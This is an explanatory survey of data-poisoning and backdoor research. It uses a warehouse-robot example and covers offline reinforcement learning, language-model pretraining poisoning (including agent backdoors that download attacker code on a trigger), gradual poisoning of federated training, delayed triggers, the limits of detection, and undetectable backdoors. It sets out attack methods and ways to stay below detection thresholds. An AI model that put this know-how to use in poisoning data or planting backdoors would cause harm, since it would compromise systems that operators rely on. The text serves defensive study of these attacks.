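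Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied general damage without a trigger. Their attacker has a limit on the combined size of all changes and decides how to divide it among the records. If δᵢ is the temporal-difference error of record i and εᵢ the size of the change to it, the attacker solves

maximise Σᵢ |δᵢ| · εᵢ, subject to Σᵢ εᵢ² ≤ C

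where C is the total budget. The solution makes each εᵢ proportional to |δᵢ|, so a record with an error of 10 gets a change ten times as large as a record with an error of 1. The attack concentrates the changes without strictly limiting how many records it touches, so it is only loosely sparse.

In the study's Walker2d tests of four offline learning methods, the attack reduced returns by 14 to 85 per cent, depending on the method and settings. Conservative Q-learning had a return of 3,718 on clean data. At the most damaging setting, random noise reduced this only to 3,152, while directed changes to random records reduced it to 2,129. Choosing high-error records reduced it to 929 with equal limits on the changes, and to 681 when the total budget was divided according to error. The direction of the changes and the choice of records therefore mattered much more than adjusting the size of each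 change.

Qiu and colleagues say the attack evades statistical detectors, but they report no detection test. Their method does not separately limit individual values to their normal range, so its largest changes might be easy to spot.

Neither study tested loss trimming, which is an obvious defence to try against both attacks because records with high temporal-difference errors also have high losses. However, a record's error can change after the attacker edits it.

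### Poison count and poison rate in language models

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead.

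The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all, including some smaller ones with half or double the usual amount of text.

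The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The effect was similar despite this more than 20-fold difference. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

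This fits the junction formula, which doesn't depend on the total size of the dataset. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them provides no direct evidence about what should follow it. Training on them could still weaken the backdoor, since it changes the same parameters. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of this effect.

Two further sets of experiments had similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned examples in total when each training batch contained many of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn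 the behaviour.

The other experiments concerned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The poisoned examples taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The figure of 250 documents applies only to making models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. More complicated behaviour, such as carrying out a harmful series of actions only in certain circumstances, might need more documents. The experiments on harmful requests poisoned the fine-tuning data, so they don't show that 250 web pages could have the same effect. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model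 into an assistant.

A low poison rate can mislead developers about their risk. Doubling the clean data roughly halves the rate, but an attacker who needs 250 documents still needs about 250. A larger dataset may make the attack easier, because it usually has more sources that an outsider can edit. Guarantees about average return treat sparse corruption as the easy case, but a low rate is less reassuring about backdoors than about average performance, because a backdoor can leave the average almost unchanged.

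### When sparse poisoning fails

The junction formula also implies that a few poisoned records should not always be enough. With 2,000 records of turning right instead of 20, the attacker would have to raise 401 rewards by 1. If turning left were better by 2 instead of 0.2, it would still be ahead after the attacker raised all 20 rewards by 1. An attacker who could change only random records would need to alter about 25,000 of the 100,000 to reach, on average, five of the 20 records of turning right.

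The weak results from random records in offline learning support the last point. There is less evidence on whether clean records of the same state protect a decision. Zhao and colleagues compared their usual trigger, a sensor value that is high but not extreme, with a median value that is common in normal operation. Clean records should contradict the common trigger more often. In Walker2d, when the trigger appeared every tenth step, the return was 2,741 with the common trigger and 452 with the rarer one. In Hopper, the common trigger still reduced the return to 32. But even without the trigger, the agent poisoned with the common value had a return of only 978, compared with 1,941 for the agent poisoned with the rarer one, apparently because it confused normal states with triggered ones.

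This is consistent with dilution by clean records but doesn't test it directly, because the two triggers may differ in other ways. Rathbun and colleagues similarly say that their attack can work in practice if triggered states are rare enough in clean training. None of the five reinforcement-learning studies seems to have kept the number of poisoned records fixed and varied the number of clean records of the same state. That experiment would show whether the formula holds for neural networks.

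The timing of the poison also matters. In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues succeeded when they spread 20,000 poisoned states evenly over training, but failed when they put them all at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Forgetting could explain the first two failures, but not the third, since no clean training followed. Perhaps the agent needs to see the poison over a longer period, as Souly and colleagues suspect for language models. Even a million poisoned states failed in Breakout, and Kiourti and colleagues note that too much poison can make the agent play worse when no trigger is present.

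These conditions suggest a defence for decisions the operator knows are important, which is to collect more clean records. Suppose the operator supervises another 1,980 right turns at the junction, and the attacker can reach only the original 20 records. Raising all 20 rewards by 11 would raise the average by only 0.11, less than the gap of 0.2, so the robot would still turn left. Collecting these records takes time, and the operator would have to repeat the work for every important decision with few records. This defence also wouldn't help against the yellow sticker, because the operator doesn't know it is a trigger and has no reason to collect clean records of it.

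## What changes when the harm comes long after the poisoning?

Besides collecting clean records, an operator can test the robot before putting it to work. This is less useful against a delayed attack, because the robot may pass the test and do harm later.

Harm from poisoning can be delayed in different ways. An attacker can spread the poison over many rounds of training, so that each change is too small to notice but the changes add up. Poison planted in one training stage can stay harmless until a later stage. A backdoor can also activate some time after its trigger appears. The theory is clearest for changes that add up. Researchers have proved that a common type of defence can fail against them and that a simple addition can repair the defence.

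### Small changes that add up

Suppose 100 warehouse robots train one shared policy. In each round, every robot uses its own records to compute a gradient, which indicates how to change the policy's parameters to reduce the loss on those records. A central server updates the policy with the average of the 100 gradients. An attacker who controls ten robots could ruin that average by sending a few enormous values. Developers therefore use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with the median or another rule that limits the effect of extreme values.

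Robust aggregation limits the harm in each round, but an error that always points in the same direction can still grow over many rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) analyses attackers who hide small shifts within the normal variation among honest gradients. The table shows what happens if a corrupt robot shifts its gradient by 0.1 standard deviations in every round. All amounts are in standard deviations of one honest gradient.

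| Rounds | Total shift | Typical total of honest noise | Shift divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 900 | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Ordinary noise varies from round to round and partly cancels, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The shift adds up in full, so although nobody could detect it in a single round, its total after 10,000 rounds is ten times as large as that of the noise.

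A server that uses only the current round's data cannot track these totals. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this can make training fail. In their model, at most a fraction δ of the workers (the robots in this example) are corrupt, and the same workers stay corrupt throughout training. They can send anything and know what the honest workers have computed. Honest gradients are correct on average and have variance at most σ².

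The theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in each round. This includes all methods without memory, such as the median and most other popular rules. For any such method, there is a simple, bowl-shaped problem on which the expected error stays at least of the order of

δσ² / μ

where μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. More training doesn't remove this error, although the proof requires slightly more workers as the number of rounds grows. In a flatter bowl, μ is smaller and the error is larger. The theorem doesn't mean that these methods fail on every problem, but the robust rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 all lost a significant amount of accuracy to an attack of this kind.

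Their remedy is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g, each worker sends a running average m of its gradients so far:

new m = (1 − β) · g + β · old m

With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 gradients. The variance of the honest workers' messages falls to about a hundredth, and their standard deviation to about a tenth. A constant shift of 0.1 doesn't shrink, so it is now as large as the remaining noise. The attackers have much less variation to hide in, so a robust rule can limit their influence more tightly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the remaining error approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

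Tests of momentum used 25 workers, of whom 5 were corrupt, or 11 for one of the attacks. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule and worked best with centred clipping, which limits how far any worker can pull the result away from that of the previous round. Against the two attacks designed to build up over time, this combination did almost as well as training without attackers. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10 per cent corrupt workers, so it does not cover these tests.

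*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses history more directly by having the server add up each worker's gradients over a period of training and exclude any worker whose total is unusually far from a typical one. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them corrupt, rules without memory reached only 21 to 33 per cent accuracy when the corrupt workers shifted the gradients by 0.3 standard deviations. The method with memory reached about 92 per cent, the same as training on honest gradients alone.

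Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to stay just below their own detection threshold. The server excluded none of the corrupt workers, but accuracy fell only to about 89 per cent. The main benefit of a memory-based limit is that an attacker who stays within it can't do much harm. However, setting the threshold required a trial run on a worker known to be honest, and such a worker isn't always available.

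### Why the source of each record matters

Both defences depend on the same workers staying corrupt. Suppose the attacker can control any ten of the 100 robots and picks new ones every round. After 10,000 rounds, each robot has sent about 1,000 shifted gradients, with a total shift of about 100. All the robots have nearly the same total, so none stands out, but the shared policy has drifted as far as before. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their negative result then applies to every method, with or without memory.

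One suggested defence is to register all participants so that an attacker can't easily pretend to be someone else. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' method can also allow for occasional swaps by periodically readmitting every worker and restarting the totals. This works if identities stay fixed between resets. A longer period between resets gives the server more evidence about each worker, but identities must then stay fixed for longer.

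These studies assume that a corrupt worker can send any gradient. A data poisoner has less freedom, because a robot with a false log still computes its gradient correctly. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a large class of smooth problems, defences designed for arbitrary gradients also give the best possible order of error against poisoned data.

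Farhadkhani and colleagues consider n workers, of whom f have completely false data, while b of the m records held by each worker are also open to corruption. The best achievable error is then of the order of

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) · (σ²/μ)

Here ζ² measures how much the data differ between honest workers, σ² measures how much they vary within one worker, and μ is again related to the shape of the loss. Suppose the attacker can falsify 1 per cent of all records. If the robots work in very different warehouses, falsifying one robot's whole log can do more harm than falsifying 1 per cent of every log. If the robots all do similar work, falsifying one whole log does the same harm or less.

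The result supports using these methods against data poisoning, but only where there are separate sources to compare. The single log of 100,000 transitions can be split into sources only if the operator recorded which robot, shift or supplier each transition came from. Even then, an attacker who edits the log after collection could spread the changes across all the sources. The guarantees also cover only average loss, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem.

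Robust aggregation can also discard honest data that are rare. In an experiment without attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits, where half the images were in one class, a quarter in another, and ever fewer in the rest. With three median-like rules, the models learned only the two largest classes and stopped at 75 per cent accuracy. Centred clipping avoided the problem. In a fleet of robots, the median might similarly discard the gradient from the one robot that had just recorded a collision.

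### A sudden collapse in a live data stream

A company that keeps training its robots on new data will probably monitor their performance and stop training if it falls. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that does its main harm before such a monitor can react. The attacker first makes small changes to the training data that leave accuracy within its normal range but make the model unusually sensitive to one later batch. A single update on that batch then causes a sudden drop in accuracy.

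In Pang and colleagues' main example, after a preparatory phase of poisoning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.09 to 27.66 per cent in one update, although the final batch was clean. Without that phase, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38 to 72.07 per cent. However, the attacker in this simulation altered the gradients directly. Attackers who could alter only the images did much less damage. With image changes of up to 16/255, the preparatory phase increased the drop in accuracy from 2.53 to 8.92 percentage points. The drop was somewhat larger when Pang and colleagues allowed larger image changes or altered the training algorithm's settings, but a data poisoner couldn't alter those settings.

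The attack is delayed and hard to see, but it is not very sparse and requires a lot of access. The attacker adapts the poison to the model's current state and, in the main tests, alters every image during the preparatory phase. When the attacker altered only a tenth of the images in each batch, the final drop was about 2 points, or 6 if the attacker also kept adjusting the final batch.

Pang and colleagues tested gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. In the example with altered gradients, accuracy after the attack was 27.66 per cent with a loose limit, 69.54 per cent with a limit ten times stricter and 80.98 per cent with a limit a hundred times stricter. Clipping worked when it was strict enough, but it also slowed ordinary training. Four anomaly detectors scored the prepared images as less unusual than images from a direct attack, because the attacker had spread the harm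 over many updates.

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial training against the same type of attack and developed a defence that compares the current model with an older copy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model that started at 86.3 per cent.

| Training method | After 100 clean batches (%) | After the preparatory poison (%) | After the final batch (%) |
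|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4 | 75.7 | 50.4 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2 | 79.7 | 75.1 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
| Comparison with an older model | 84.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |

Adversarial training reduced the final drop in accuracy from about 25 points to less than 5. This fits its earlier success against small changes to images, since the attacker here also makes small changes and doesn't alter the labels. The method still helps when the harm is delayed, but as usual it lowers accuracy on clean data, here from 86.3 to 77.2 per cent. Accuracy in the poisoned tests looks better than this only because those tests ended after a few batches.

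The preparation in these tests wasn't well hidden. With ordinary training, accuracy had already fallen by more than 10 points after a single poisoned batch, a drop that monitoring test accuracy would have revealed. The experiment is good evidence that the defences limit sudden damage, but weaker evidence about a patient attacker who keeps accuracy steady for weeks.

The defence compares the current model with an older one. The attacker designs each poisoned image for the current model and, as a side effect, the two models tend to disagree about it more than about a clean image. The defence applies a correction to images with large disagreements and mostly leaves the others alone, so it does little harm on clean data.

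The comparison depends heavily on how far back the defender looks. For VGG-11, one type of network, the average disagreement with a model from 4 epochs (passes through the training data) earlier was 0.33 for poisoned images and 0.52 for clean ones, so the clean images would have looked more suspicious. With a model from 36 epochs earlier, the averages were 14.54 for poisoned images and 5.70 for clean ones. For ResNet, the poisoned images already had the higher average at 4 epochs.

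An attacker who knows about this comparison can try to keep the two models in agreement, but Zhu and colleagues found that doing so weakened the attack. As they required closer agreement, the final drop under ordinary training shrank from 30 points to 5. The defence still needs a model from before the poisoning. If the attacker has influenced the data from the start, both models may have learned from poison, and comparing them may reveal nothing. The same problem could affect other methods that collect evidence over time, such as a sequential detector tested on world-model data.

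### Poison that takes effect in a later training stage

Developers often train an agent on a fixed log, then let it improve by acting in the real environment. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang show how poison in the log can leave the offline policy intact and harm the agent only once it starts learning online.

The attack exploits the agent's Q-values for actions that don't appear in the log. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a familiar aisle worth 6 or a shortcut behind the racks that is really worth −20 but never appears in the log. The robot's learning method is cautious about unfamiliar actions, but with no evidence about the shortcut, it estimates the value at 2. Suppose poisoned rewards then raise both estimates by 5.

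| Stage | Estimate for the aisle | Estimate for the shortcut | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 6 | 2 | Aisle |
| Poisoned log | 11 | 7 | Aisle |
| After some online trips through the aisle | 6 | 7 | Shortcut |
| After some online trips through the shortcut | 6 | −20 | Aisle |

The poisoned log doesn't change the robot's choice, so a test after offline training finds nothing wrong. The robot then corrects its estimate for the aisle using unpoisoned experience, which makes the shortcut look better. It eventually learns that the shortcut is bad and recovers, but only after some bad trips.

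Yu and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated robots by changing the rewards of 2 per cent of the transitions. The offline returns remained similar to those of an agent trained on clean data. During online training, the return fell from about 3,000 to 2,600 for the Hopper robot and from about 3,800 to 2,500 for Walker2d. An attacker with access to the victim's model could reduce Hopper's return to 2,000. Raising the rewards of random transitions by equal amounts did almost no harm, so the attack's success depended on how the attacker distributed the changes.

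In the warehouse log, 2 per cent would be 2,000 transitions. The attacker could also make large changes, altering a reward by as much as 5 when Hopper's rewards range from 0 to 6. A simple check on the reward range might have caught some of these changes, but Yu and colleagues tested no defence. They expect the victim to recover after enough online training, so the danger is mainly in the period before then, when a simulated robot would temporarily lose reward but a real one might hit somebody.

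Even an operator who notices the drop may not suspect poisoning. Agents often get worse for a while when they move from offline to online training, because they meet situations that the log didn't cover. Comparing the agent with one trained on a trusted log would help separate the two causes, but an operator who had such a log would probably have used it for the original training.

The victim in these experiments had some protection against uncertainty, because its offline method, conservative Q-learning, keeps value estimates low for rare actions. The poison counteracted this by raising the estimates, and the online method that followed had no such safeguard. A robust method in the offline stage therefore doesn't protect the online stage if it relies on estimates that the attacker has already changed.

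Language models go through several training stages too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether poison in the first stage can control an agent after clean training in every later stage. Souly and colleagues had left this question open when they found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. The first stage used 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. The later stages used only clean data to teach the models to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The attack succeeded if the finished agent tried to download and run a program from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared.

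One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in text that the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear in an ordinary user request. The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path (%) | Rare string (%) |
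|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The figure of 92.7 per cent counts an attack as successful if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent with an 8 per cent chance of issuing it on each independent attempt would score about 93 per cent. The measure makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it overstates the risk in any single use.

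The clean later stages hardly weakened the strongest backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary file path, the attack success rate was 92.0 per cent after instruction training, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after the final stage. The rate had been low just after the first stage because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested the model then, even with the right trigger, would have seen much less of the backdoor than appeared later.

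The format of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. The figures in the table come from documents that described the harmful behaviour in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations were much less effective, with success rates of 3.2 per cent for the file path and zero for the rare string in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a general belief about what to do. This would explain their results, but they didn't test it directly.

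Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on a standard set of clean requests, and issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on another set. They were about as good as clean models at choosing the right command.

The success rate rose with model size in every configuration, but the largest model tested is small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues. The attack also became much weaker with less poison. In a single run with the rare string and a poison rate of 0.0005 per cent (2,500 documents), it succeeded on 1.4 per cent of prompts, against 20.0 per cent in a comparable run at the usual rate. Hu and colleagues discuss filtering the training data and restricting what agents may do, but they didn't test either defence or adversarial training.

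### Backdoors that wait after the trigger

A backdoor can also take effect some time after the trigger appears. Suppose the warehouse robot passes a yellow sticker, drives normally for another 300 steps and then stops in front of a fire door. Attack success rate is usually measured while the trigger is present, so it would be zero for this attack.

Such a delay requires some form of memory. If a policy depends only on the robot's current state, then once the sticker is out of view, the robot will behave exactly as it would have without it, unless the sticker has left some other change behind. A network may carry information from earlier steps, or an agent may keep notes or a record of its conversation. The environment can also serve as memory. For example, the sticker might make the robot leave a pallet in the wrong place, where another robot hits it an hour later.

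Adversarial training would struggle to find this behaviour. The usual search looks for a change to the input that raises the loss on that input. When the robot sees the sticker, its action is still correct, so nothing leads the search to select the sticker. A search over whole runs could find the harm in principle, but the runs would have to be long enough to include the failure, and the search would have to connect it with something that happened hundreds of steps earlier.

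Discounting makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.99, a collision worth −100 that happens 300 steps later counts as about −5 when the robot sees the sticker. A planner that optimises the discounted return may accept this loss for a small immediate gain. If training and test runs end after 200 steps, as in the original log, a collision at step 300 never appears.

A single round of testing can still bound the failure rate. If 3,000 independent test runs show no failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This bound applies only to the tested version of the policy, in similar conditions and over runs of the same length. It does not cover a policy that has since learned from new data, failures triggered by a sticker that never appeared in the tests, or harm that begins after the test has ended.

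The operator can deal with some of these gaps. Freezing the policy after the test prevents later training from activating the poison, but the robot then can't adapt when the warehouse changes. The operator can instead let the robot keep learning, repeat the test after every training stage, and keep older versions to go back to if needed. None of these measures helps with a backdoor that waits for some time after its trigger appears before acting. To cover a delay of 10,000 steps, test runs would have to be 50 times as long as the original ones and still include the trigger.

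## Can poisoned records be told apart from normal ones?

Tests of the trained robot can miss a delayed attack, so the operator may prefer to remove false records before training, which researchers call data sanitisation. This works well against crude poisoning but becomes much harder when the false records are few or resemble normal ones. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic and remains even with a very good detector.

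### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an attacker has falsified 251 of the 1,000,000 records in a log. A detector catches 90 per cent of the false records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 226 false records and 9,997 honest ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. In general,

share of correct alarms = εt / (εt + (1 − ε)f)

where ε is the poison rate, t is the share of poisoned records the detector catches, and f is the share of clean records it flags. When poison is sparse, f matters much more than t. A detector that caught every false record would raise the share of correct alarms only from 2.2 to 2.4 per cent, whereas cutting f from 1 to 0.02 per cent would make more than half of the alarms correct.

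The effect of the false alarms depends on how the operator handles the flagged records. Checking each one against another source, such as the scanner at the bay door, would take about 170 hours at one record a minute. Deleting them all is quicker, but it removes 1 per cent of the honest data and leaves 25 of the 251 false records. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model but 100 could not, so a filter this good would probably have stopped their attack. But five false records were enough to send the robot into the narrow aisle, so 25 could still do harm if they all concerned the same decision.

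As with loss trimming, the 9,997 honest records this filter deletes could include every collision in the log, because most detectors look for unusual records.

### Noticing poison without finding it

Suppose the operator looks for false records by scoring how unusual each record is, for example by measuring the gap between the robot's recorded position and the position predicted from the previous record. The scores of honest records follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of false records follow the same curve, shifted upwards by μ. According to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), the interesting cases are those in which the shifted scores are rare and irregularly placed in the data, and μ is only 2 or 3 standard deviations.

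The operator may want to know whether the log contains any poison at all, or which records are poisoned. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied the first problem, building on results by Ingster. They had in mind uses such as finding covert radio signals. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, cover both problems. For n records, the theory expresses the poison rate and the shift as

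ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n)

so a larger β means sparser poison and a larger r means a larger shift. With 251 false records in 1,000,000, β is 0.6. The table gives the condition for reaching each goal when n is very large, and the smallest shift this implies, in standard deviations, for three logs.

| Goal | Condition | 251 in 1,000,000 | 10 in 1,000,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that the log contains poison | r > β − ½ if β is between ½ and ¾; r > (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is larger | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
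| Identify most of the poisoned records | r > β | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Identify all of them and flag no others | r > (1 + √(1 − β))² | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

In the first log, a shift between 1.7 and 4.1 standard deviations can reveal that somebody has poisoned the data, but not which records are false. Below 4.1, no method makes substantially fewer mistakes than calling every record clean. The last two columns show that the same ten false records are harder to find in a larger log.

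With a shift of 2.5, a test can detect poison without identifying which records are false. The average score doesn't reveal the poison, because 251 shifted records among a million raise it by only 0.0006, which is less than its normal sampling error of 0.001. Donoho and Jin instead use higher criticism, which counts the scores above many different thresholds and compares each count with the number expected by chance. About 32 honest records and 17 false ones would score above 4. That total is three standard deviations above the count expected without poison, which is fairly strong evidence of poison, though somewhat weaker after allowing for the many thresholds tried. But about two thirds of the records above 4 would be honest, and more than 230 of the false ones would score below it.

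Identification starts to work when the shift reaches 4.1. Flagging every score above 4.1 would then catch about half of the false records and only about 21 honest ones.

These boundaries become exact only as the number of records grows without limit, and a million records are too few to detect a shift of 1.7 reliably. At that shift, a threshold of 3.3 would flag about 14 poisoned records and about 480 normal ones, but the number of normal ones varies by about 22 from log to log, which is more than the 14 that poisoning adds.

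The theory also assumes that the operator knows exactly how the scores of clean records vary. If clean records produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts, even a clean log will contain a suspicious number of scores above 4. Donoho and Jin assume that scores are independent, but the scores of transitions from the same run are not. Jin and Ke show that limited dependence leaves the detection boundary unchanged if the operator knows the pattern of dependence.

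Higher criticism has an advantage against weakly structured attacks because the operator does not need to know the number of false records or the size of the shift in advance. However, the simple model assumes that all false records have the same shift. More importantly, the method works only if poisoning shifts the records' scores, and an attacker who knows how the operator calculates the scores can choose false records with a shift close to zero.

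Knowing that a log contains false records is useful even when the operator can't identify them, because the operator can reject the whole log or ask its supplier how it was made.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

A better score is hard to find because a backdoor may not look unusual. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

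In one example, an attacker adds hats to some photographs of cats in ImageNet. The labels are still correct and a cat in a hat is plausible, but the trained network becomes more likely to call other things cats when they wear hats. In another example, nobody changes the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network choose that class, just as a planted trigger would.

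The warehouse log could present the same problem. Genuine records might show that the robot gets a higher reward for stopping at a red light, and false ones that it gets a higher reward for stopping at a yellow sticker. Both patterns link something the camera detects to an action that is rewarded. Someone who had only the log and knew nothing about warehouses would have no reason to reject one and keep the other.

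Classical robust statistics avoids this problem by assuming that clean data follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of natural images. They conclude that every defence against backdoors must rely on some assumption, and identify four common ones.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows this can make them blend in |
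| The trigger has a certain size or shape | A natural-looking trigger, such as a hat, may not fit |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Correctly labelled poison may do so |
| The features needed for good accuracy each appear in many clean examples | Some important features are rare |

The last assumption is especially doubtful for the robot's log, where collisions are rare.

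Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output changes when the training set contains one more example with that feature:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature after training on k other examples with it. A rare dog breed has high strength because each additional picture helps the network recognise it, while the presence of some sky has low strength. A backdoor must have high strength at some k, since the trigger has no effect without poison but produces the attacker's chosen output once there is enough.

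To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded how including each image in training changed the networks' answers on the others. They then searched for groups of images with the largest effect on one another and, in most tests, removed the most suspicious 10 per cent of the data. The tests covered eight attacks with poison rates of 1.5 to 10 per cent. The defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11 and 76 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, and reduced accuracy on clean images by 1 to 3 points. The best earlier method did slightly better against six of the attacks but worse against the other two, where its accuracy on triggered images was 82 and 71 per cent.

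Even the lowest poisoning rate meant 750 images, so these attacks were not sparse. At that rate, at least 85 per cent of the images removed were clean. The assumption can also fail when there is too much poison. In one test at 5 per cent, a random half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Smaller random subsets solved the problem, but the researchers could see that the method was missing the poison because they had planted it themselves.

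Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the weaker one. That makes sense for a developer who worries about anyone exploiting the network. It is less satisfactory for the robot's operator, because the method might remove the records about red lights and leave those about yellow stickers. But the argument shows only that the data alone may not be enough to identify the poisoned records, and the operator can often use information from outside the log. A supervisor knows that stickers have no meaning in the warehouse, and the scanner at the bay door shows whether a delivery happened.

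### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A company that buys a trained model may be able to examine only the model, not its training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious developer can sometimes plant a backdoor so that no practical test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, unless the tester can break standard encryption methods.

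The developer keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the model gives the wrong answer, and nobody without it can use the backdoor to find such changes. The changes can be much smaller than those needed for ordinary adversarial examples. For an input of d numbers, an ordinary change has a length of about √d, while the backdoor needs only about d^c for some small c. With 10,000 numbers and c = 0.1, that is about 2.5 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors. Checking that the developer ran the agreed training algorithm doesn't rule out the backdoor, because the developer can hide it in the random numbers that the algorithm uses.

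This attacker controls the training itself, so the proof doesn't show that poisoned data can be undetectable. The proof is relevant to an operator who buys a finished policy and plans to inspect it for backdoors, because an inspection that finds none may be very weak evidence that there are none.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

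Their approach comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs, and a user wants to know 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the two answers, 27 and 23. The program may give the wrong answer for 20 + 30, but the user never asks for that sum. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certain to be right.

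Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that are accurate on average but may be wrong on inputs an attacker has chosen. When the true answers are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can query the model at random points that each look like an ordinary input, then combine the answers. An attacker who has corrupted the model's answer for one particular input gains nothing, because the defender doesn't rely on that answer. Averaging over inputs close to the original one, a common defence against adversarial examples, would be less safe, since an attacker can corrupt the answers for all of those inputs.

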